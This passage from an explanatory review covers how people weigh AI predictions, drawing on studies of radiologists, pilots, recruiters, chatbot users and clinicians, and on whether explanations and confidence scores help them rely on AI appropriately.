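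|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence with a ratio of 4, used correctly | 2.33 × 4 = 9.33 | 90% |
| The same evidence at half weight (b = 0.5) | 2.33 × 2 = 4.67 | 82% |
| Overlapping evidence that adds a ratio of only 1.5, used correctly | 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 | 78% |
| The same evidence, with the overlap ignored | 2.33 × 4 = 9.33 | 90% |

Automation neglect leaves some of the prediction's information unused, but if the person weighs their own information correctly (d = 1), it never makes a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. The person's estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so if it crosses the threshold for treatment, the correct estimate would cross it too. Automation bias can make a decision worse because the estimate moves too far. Suppose an operation requires a probability of at least 80%, and the prediction should move the radiologist's estimate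 from 70% to 78%. If she gives the prediction double weight, her estimate rises to 84% and she operates when she should not.

Ignoring overlap can lead to the same overshooting, and it can even move a person in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a suspicious patch and estimates a 50% chance, and the model's prediction is 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition because it is twice the usual rate, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.4. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would therefore go up to 71%. But the model's prediction already takes the same patch into account, and it would probably be higher if the condition were present, so for this patient 30% may be evidence against the condition. If the true likelihood ratio is one half, the radiologist should have gone down to 33%.

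### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested which of these mistakes professionals make. They varied the AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history separately, so a radiologist might see the X-ray alone, with either one, or with both. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change the likely diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch suggests pneumonia in a patient with a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

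Most participants worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task resembled their ordinary work. Before starting, they learned how accurate the model had been in earlier research and that it used only the X-ray, and they looked at its output for 50 example patients. One group of 159 read X-rays from 60 patients each, with 15 different patients in each condition. The other 68, including 33 at a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the AI. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

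The model had an AUC of 0.85 against the verdicts of the five-specialist panel, better than 78% of the radiologists. A simple statistical combination of a radiologist's unaided answer and the model's prediction reached 0.88, so the radiologists' answers added information to the model's predictions.

Yet showing the radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their average performance. The researchers measured error as the gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the panel's verdict, counted as 1 for present and 0 for absent. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. Adding the AI's prediction raised it by 0.003, which could easily be chance, while adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The radiologists did use the predictions, since their estimates moved towards them, and they spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had them. A bonus for accuracy,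 offered to some at random, made no clear difference.

### When the predictions helped and when they harmed

The average effect of the predictions was nearly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with predictions when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when the model was unsure. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been uncertain on their own, and hurt the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

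A correct Bayesian would not show this pattern, and neither would someone whose only mistake was to give the AI too little weight. To estimate how much each prediction added to what the radiologist had already seen, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided answers and the AI's predictions together. They then fitted several versions of the formula to the data, with and without signal dependence neglect, to find out which would produce the pattern.

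In the version that fit best, the radiologists ignored the overlap, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. They gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that would be right if its evidence were independent of theirs, and gave their own information nearly full weight. With these values, the radiologist in the table above would go from 70% to 75%. That is close to the 78% she should reach given the overlap, because underweighting the AI partly offsets the effect of ignoring the overlap. But when ignoring the overlap moves her in the wrong direction, giving the AI less weight makes that move smaller without reversing it.

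Something like this happened when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists who saw such predictions gave higher probabilities on average than they had without them, whereas a correct Bayesian would have gone lower. The researchers also sorted the cases by how a person who ignored the overlap would go wrong:

| If the person ignores the overlap, the update is | Share of cases | Change in error with the AI | Change for a correct Bayesian |
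|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction and not too large | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| In the right direction but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by the shares, the radiologists' changes in error add up to about +0.002, while the Bayesian benchmark's add up to −0.077, or roughly a third of the original error. This is a generous estimate of what the radiologists missed, because the benchmark learned how to interpret each radiologist's answers from the panel's verdicts, which the radiologists never saw.

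Fear of being sued does not seem to explain the results. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and their clearest gains came in these cases. If they were worried about being sued for missing a disease, they might have raised their estimates when the AI's was higher but refused to lower them when it was lower.

The formula describes how much weight people give the AI but not why. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overrated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. The weights also differ among radiologists, and 48% of those in the chest X-ray experiment did better with the AI than without it.

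### How much depends on the panel and the model

The panel's verdict is an expert opinion, and five specialists can share a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other standards. In the table, a negative number means that the information reduced the radiologists' error:

| Standard | Radiologists the AI outperformed | Effect of AI predictions | Effect of clinical history |
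|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average above 50% | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Panel's average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Only cases where the panel was clear | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Consensus of other participants who saw the history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Consensus of other participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The claim that the AI was better than most radiologists depends on using the specialist panel's judgments as the standard. Measured against the consensus of the other participants, the AI ranks slightly below the middle of the group. That consensus may favour the participants, who could share habits that the model lacks, but the specialists all came from one hospital and may also share habits.

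The finding that AI predictions didn't help is more certain. They gave no clear improvement under any of these standards except one, which scored radiologists against the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict. Under that standard, the AI reduced error by 0.006.

The benefit of clinical history is less certain than the main result suggests. It is too small to distinguish from chance when the analysis covers only clear cases, or when the researchers correct each radiologist's probabilities for miscalibration. It disappears when the standard for accuracy comes from people who never saw the history, but this is expected, because using the history can't improve accuracy measured that way.

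Some diseases have a definitive test, which avoids the problem. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists look for prostate cancer in MRI scans of 75 patients whose biopsy results were known. The radiologists diagnosed each patient alone, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Unlike the chest radiologists, they improved with the model's help, but they still did worse than the model alone because they followed it too rarely. A majority vote of the assisted radiologists could beat the model, which suggests that their judgment added useful information to its predictions. Eight people are too few to generalize to other radiologists, but the study makes it less likely that radiologists only appear to underuse AI because the standard used to judge them is flawed.

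The AI in the chest X-ray experiment, CheXpert, is also old. It dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues first circulated their results in 2023. A better model would probably give fewer of the middling predictions that made radiologists' assessments worse, so assistance might now help on average. If the new model also read the clinical history, radiologists would have less to add, and their evidence would overlap more with the model's. The values of b and d could change too, since they come from radiologists who had seen only fifty examples of the model's output and received no feedback on whether it was right.

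### When the model repeats what the person knows

Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out how much harm ignoring overlap can do. They start by splitting the effect of assistance into two parts:

improvement = value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge − penalty for misusing it.

Even a very accurate AI can give an expert little new information. If it improves by extracting more from the evidence the expert already uses, its test scores rise but the expert learns little.

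To measure the overlap, they imagine that the person and the AI each base an estimate on a set of cues, all equally informative. The overlap coefficient, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses 27 cues and the person has seen 18 of them, λ is two thirds. Let g be the amount of general knowledge about such cases, h the amount of information in the person's cues, and a the amount in the AI's. The expected squared errors are then

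person alone: 1 / (g + h)

AI alone: 1 / (g + a)

person with AI, ignoring the overlap: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = g + h + a.

The term 2λa / T² is the cost of overlap. As an illustration, suppose the person has 30 cues, general knowledge is worth another 30, and two thirds of the AI's cues are always familiar to the person. Taking 30 cues as one unit of information gives these errors:

| AI's cues | New to the person | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Correct Bayesian with AI |
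|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 27 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 39 | 13 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.427 |

The weakest AI makes the person's estimates worse, because counting six familiar cues twice adds more error than the three new ones remove. The middle AI produces complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The strongest AI improves the person's estimates, but the person would do even better by using the AI's estimate alone. Someone who applied Bayes' rule correctly would gain from all three AIs and always do at least slightly better than the AI alone.

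If the overlap is below one half, most of the AI's cues are new to the person, and even a weak AI helps a person who ignores the overlap. If the overlap is above one half, the AI helps such a person only once it reaches a certain strength (20 cues in this example). If the overlap is high enough (above three quarters here), the person and the AI together never do better than the better of them would alone.

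Amin and colleagues argue that improving an AI will not much change the overlap between its information and what people already know if it keeps using the same data, because it will pick up familiar and unfamiliar cues in about the same proportions. A new source of data could change the overlap. They recommend training models to predict what people miss instead of what people already know.

Nobody has yet measured the overlap coefficient in a real workplace. The model also assumes that people give the AI's estimate as much weight as its accuracy would justify if it were independent. The chest radiologists gave it far less, which should reduce the harm from double-counting. The theory therefore explains how an accurate AI can make a competent person perform worse, but a hospital can't yet use it to predict whether a particular AI will do so.

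### Knowing something the model does not

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend to average their own prediction with the model's, using about the same weights every time. The paper calls this naïve advice weighting. Someone who has information the model lacks should instead follow the model closely in ordinary cases and depart from it when that information matters.

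Suppose a shop manager averages the model's sales forecasts with personal guesses, which run about 20 units too high. For one product, the model forecasts 100 and the manager, who has no extra information, guesses 120. The average is 110, but the best forecast is 100. For another product, the model again forecasts 100, but the manager knows that a school has just ordered 40 extra and guesses 160. The average is 130, but the best forecast is 140. The manager's weight of advice was one half both times, which was too low for the first product, where it should have been 1, and too high for the second, where it should have been one third.

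Balakrishnan and colleagues had online participants predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm, and found that participants' habit of averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked reduced error by 34%.

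*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* takes this idea further. It proposes asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information that they have and the algorithm lacks, rather than asking them for a forecast of their own. The shop manager would answer 0 for the first product and 40 for the second, giving forecasts of 100 and 140. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. A person who makes a full forecast has to re-estimate everything the algorithm has already taken into account, and adds error each time.

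The chest radiologists may have been averaging too. Those who saw the clinical history moved towards the AI's predictions about as far as those who did not, although the history sometimes gave them a reason to disagree. The instructions told them that the AI used only the X-ray, but they still treated its predictions as independent of their own reading of the same image. Telling people what information a model uses may help them notice what it lacks, as it did with the sales forecasts, but may not help them give less weight to a prediction based on information they have already considered.

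## Why do people accept wrong predictions, and does experience help?

The chest radiologists looked at the X-ray but sometimes weighed the evidence wrongly and moved towards a misleading prediction. Other people stop looking at the evidence because the model is usually right. Others would have admitted that they didn't know the answer if they had no model, but they treat its answer as settling the question. All of them end up agreeing with the model, so their final answers alone don't show which mistake each person made.

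### Missing what the machine misses

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They steered with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid was not a machine learning model, but these students were in much the same position as someone using one that is usually accurate. The researchers told them that the gauges and the map were always right and that the aid sometimes made mistakes.

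Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Students who had the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But a student who followed the aid every time without looking at the gauges would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing to the aid's performance.

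People make an omission error when they miss an event because a machine did not announce it, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, attributes both to automation bias. The term fits omissions because, when a machine usually gives warnings, the lack of one is also evidence, and people can give it too much weight.

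The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today (2000) reports other explanations that Skitka considered: people take short cuts, make less effort when they share a task, and treat computers as authorities. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as students working alone.

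### Failing to look, or looking and deferring

Commission errors could happen because people never check the gauges, or because they check them and believe the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with one failing engine. The computer indicated that engine 1 was failing, but the gauges indicated it was engine 2. The students knew how often each source was right and had to decide which engine to shut down.

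The students mostly followed the more reliable source. When the computer and the gauges were equally reliable, they showed no clear preference. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look at the other evidence. But the students only read two percentages on a page, without having to watch gauges or fly a plane, so the experiment can't rule out that a busy pilot would look at a gauge and still defer to the computer.

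Experiments with professional pilots suggest that the two explanations can overlap. According to Aviation Today, researchers reminded pilots that five other signs could confirm an engine fire, then gave them a false fire warning during a simulated flight. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, but the same pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. These pilots may sincerely believe that they checked, so asking people whether they verified a prediction is a poor way to find out. The study also found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

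The chest radiologists are better evidence that people can look and still make mistakes. They counted the same evidence twice, and telling them to look again would not have corrected that.

### When a better model reduces effort

Checking a prediction takes effort, and it finds fewer errors as the AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a mathematical model to show how a more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter and a wrong one 0. A thorough check always reveals the right decision, but the effort subtracts 0.1, so checking is worth 0.9.

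If the AI's prediction has an 80% chance of being right, the recruiter does better by checking it and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves and the chance rises to 92%, the recruiter does better by following it unchecked, and is now wrong in 8% of cases. This is a sensible choice for the recruiter, whose expected payoff is 0.92 from following the prediction and 0.9 from checking it. The employer is worse off, because bad hires harm it and it gains nothing from the effort the recruiter saves.

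Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, and the instructions stated how accurate the AI was. The table shows results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

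| | No AI | AI about 75% accurate | AI about 85% accurate | AI over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

This experiment is weak evidence that a better AI makes people perform worse, though people often cite it as proof. Recruiters with the 75% AI made only one percentage point more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did better on a score that counted their confidence as well as their correctness, but that difference was barely statistically significant.

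The time figures are stronger evidence, though they don't quite show people becoming inattentive. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer. A visibly imperfect AI seems to have made people work harder than they would have alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time without any recruiters. By overruling it, the recruiters lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even recruiters who had been told that their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Judged by expected results, these recruiters relied on the AI too little. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model assumes that people can find the right answer by making an effort, but these recruiters were right only 72% of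 the time on their own.

Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. For example, participants were told that the better AI had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so the wording might explain part of the difference in behaviour. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky provides further evidence that people make less effort when a model is confident.

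### Cognitive surrender

A chatbot can give people a complete answer before they have started thinking about the question. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting such an answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator for a step in one's own reasoning.

They tested the idea with seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

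People opened the chatbot for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer on their own. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem:

| | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
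|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If these effects held, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. It was right about half the time, so it helped slightly more than it hurt. This result depends on the puzzles being hard. If people could have solved nearly all of them alone, the chatbot could have raised their accuracy only slightly but lowered it a lot.

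Access to the chatbot also raised people's reported confidence, which averaged 77% among people who had it and 65% among those who did not. People who received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

That experiment also tested whether people would take more care if they had a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. This suggests that many people could have caught the errors but had not tried. However, the feedback also let them discover that the chatbot was unreliable, and because the researchers always combined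 feedback with payment, the results don't show which mattered more.

Payment and feedback helped people just as much when they had no chatbot. Compared with working alone, using a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by about 12 points among people without payment or feedback and by about 19 points among those with both. These estimates are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but they provide no evidence that payment and feedback reduced the harm from the chatbot's errors.

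In another experiment, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. The limit did not clearly change how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

The experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so they cannot show whether people stopped thinking, as the name "surrender" suggests. Someone who copied the chatbot at once looks the same in the data as someone who worked on the puzzle, doubted their own answer and deferred. Deferring could also be sensible, since people had good reason to expect a chatbot to solve short puzzles. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, quotes Shaw as saying that using AI is not irrational and that it can improve judgement in many settings.

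### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could get an answer from a language model.

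The researchers chose questions that this model would almost always get wrong, so the results measure how vulnerable people are to bad advice, not how using AI affects their accuracy in general. Newer and stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly.

In one of the experiments, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. Across the groups not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Replacing "I don't know" with a guess cannot lower the share of correct answers, so some people must have given the AI's wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone.

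Three of the experiments also tested payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined:

| Experiment | Payment? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
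| 843 people, advice on request, reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 853 people, advice shown automatically, reminders of the payment | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Under these rules, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment with 843 people, paid participants without AI lost about half a cent per question on average. Those with AI lost about 6 cents, because they answered 92% of the questions and were usually wrong. Payment made people more careful. Paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and gave more correct answers when AI was available. But they declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

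In the experiment with 812 people, unpaid participants reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when an answer reads smoothly, people need less knowledge before they feel ready to give one.

A simpler explanation is that people trusted the model. Someone who has looked up a fact in a source they believe is reliable has no reason to say "I don't know", and these participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. The researchers acknowledge they can't yet separate trust from the effect of fluency. A study could test this by telling people that the model is usually wrong about such details, then checking whether reading its answer still makes them less likely to say "I don't know".

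Advice can also make people less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them, then saw a different estimate labelled as coming from AI. Their confidence fell, especially if they rejected the advice. The advice contradicted an answer they had already committed to, whereas someone with no answer to a film question may feel that advice fills a gap. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment had no control group without advice.

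### Whether experts resist

Experts have more knowledge with which to catch a wrong prediction. Two experiments in radiology compared readers with different amounts of experience.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study in which radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 82%. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced, 25% among those with moderate experience and 46% among the most experienced. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced got over half of those cases wrong.

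*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper difference. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in scans of the brain. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers rated these scans as normal:

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
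|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With so few readers, one unusually careful or careless person could change a whole row. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the false findings included a blood vessel that widens where it branches off, which a specialist may recognise at a glance and a beginner would have to look up. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, this means that expertise reduces the effort of checking. Romeo and Conti likewise report that people overtrust a system more often when its output is hard to verify.

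General knowledge of AI does not offer the same protection. Sánchez also reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Physicians may learn from such training that models make mistakes, but not how to tell which diagnosis is wrong.

Resisting a model helps only when the model is wrong. Among the recruiters, the AI that was right more than 99% of the time raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for the less experienced and 11 for the more experienced. The gap could be due to chance, but Dell'Acqua reports that experienced recruiters were generally more likely to decide for themselves. Experience may therefore help people most when it lets them see what is wrong with a particular prediction, and may lower their accuracy when it only makes them more confident in themselves.

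### Learning from feedback

People who use a model for months might learn when to distrust it, but only if they find out whether its predictions were right. A radiologist who clears a scan on a model's advice may never hear that the patient had cancer. The recruiters received feedback on 12 practice applications, eight of which they judged with their AI's help. They received none after that, and the benefit they gained from the AI barely changed between the first and second halves of the remaining task.

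Even with feedback, the first few cases can mislead users. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and its errors are independent. About 36% of new users (0.95 to the power of 20) would see no errors in their first 20 cases, and might stop checking before they saw the model's first mistake. Others would see two or three errors early on and might give up on a good model, as many of Dietvorst's participants did. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can damage trust especially badly.

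People who know how often a model is wrong may also not know which kinds of cases it gets wrong. A doctor may know that a model is right 95% of the time without noticing that it is usually wrong about patients with pacemakers. If one patient in 50 has a pacemaker, the doctor would see only about four in 200 cases, too few to reveal much of a pattern.

### After the model is gone

People can keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had volunteers classify images in a simulated medical task. Those who had help from a model that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake tended to make that mistake too, and continued to do so when they later worked without the model. Removing a biased model may therefore not remove its bias from the decisions of people who learned the task with it. The effect may be weaker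 in trained doctors, who have more knowledge than new volunteers with which to judge a model's predictions.

Trained doctors may instead lose skills they already had. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Sánchez reports that after doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before.

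The doctors may have become less watchful, or less practised at searching the whole image. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as in the patients or the doctors' workload, could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the fall as a reason for further research, not as proof that AI erodes skill. The study also can't establish whether any loss of skill would last, since a doctor who is out of practice might recover after a few weeks without AI.

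Losing some skill may be acceptable if the AI is nearly always available. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose that, compared with before it had AI, a clinic's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the AI was on and 6 points lower when it was off. The clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used the AI for more than 40% of them. Patients examined without the AI would still be worse off than before, and if the system failed for a week, the clinic would have to rely on doctors who had become worse at working without it.

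Researchers could test for lost skill directly by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then having all of them examine patients without it.

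## Do explanations, confidence scores and forced reflection improve reliance?

People accept some wrong predictions because they rarely see the model fail, or because checking its predictions takes too much work. Designers have tried to help by showing explanations or confidence scores, making people think before they accept a prediction, or adding a second adviser.

### Explanations as arguments for the answer

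An explanation is supposed to reveal faulty reasoning. If a model rates a beer review as positive and the screen highlights "great" in "a great disappointment", a reader should see the mistake at once. Software can choose which words to highlight by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the model's output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this method among several others.

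In early experiments, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the models in those experiments were more accurate than the people, so accuracy may have improved only because people followed the models more. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

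Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered the law school admission questions whose results Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Participants who had the model's help saw its prediction and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the law school questions.

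On all three tasks, people who saw the model's prediction and confidence score did better than people alone or the model alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the model. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not clearly improve results on any task, even when a person had picked the words to highlight.

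On beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. People found most of the model's mistakes on book reviews easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes made them wary of the model.

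The researchers also tried showing people reasons for two answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with these predictions less often, but their final accuracy was no higher. Someone who doubts a prediction still has to work out the right answer.

An explanation of this kind supports whatever the model predicted, so it makes wrong predictions more convincing too. Sun adds that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A reader who finds no fault in such an explanation has learned little about whether the prediction is sound.

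### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations fail to reduce overreliance when checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. In Dell'Acqua's recruiter example, checking was worth slightly less than following a good model unchecked (0.9 against 0.92). If an explanation halved the effort of checking, checking would be worth 0.95, so the recruiter would check again.

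Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance, which they defined as how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. Giving the same route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

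In a further test, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. All 15 people who saw this version rejected every wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject a suggestion when they can plainly see it is wrong, though the group was small, and a designer who can mark an error automatically could usually have the model correct it instead. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

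Mazes are an unusually favourable case because the user can check the answer by following the route. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. Highlighted words in a review don't allow this kind of check. Nor does a bright patch on an X-ray, because a radiologist still has to decide what the patch is. The maze result is therefore more likely to apply to a model that cites a document the user can open than to one that lists the features that most influenced its prediction.

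### Confidence scores

A calibrated confidence score could help people choose when to follow a model. Suppose a radiologist and a model are each right 80% of the time. The model reports 95% confidence in half the cases and 65% in the other half, and it is right at those rates. If the radiologist is equally accurate on both halves, she can follow the model only when it reports 95% and be right 87.5% of the time overall. Calibration alone is not enough, because the score also has to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong.

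In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI's advice when its confidence labels match its accuracy and when they don't. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles the label was what the researchers call calibrated, meaning high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was the wrong way round, and on the other five it was "medium".

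| | Label matched the advice | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Odds of wrongly keeping a first answer, relative to rightly switching | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Odds of wrongly switching, relative to rightly keeping a first answer | 0.14 | 0.46 |

In the last two rows, a value above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it. When the AI gave the right answer but expressed low confidence, people who had been wrong mostly stayed wrong.

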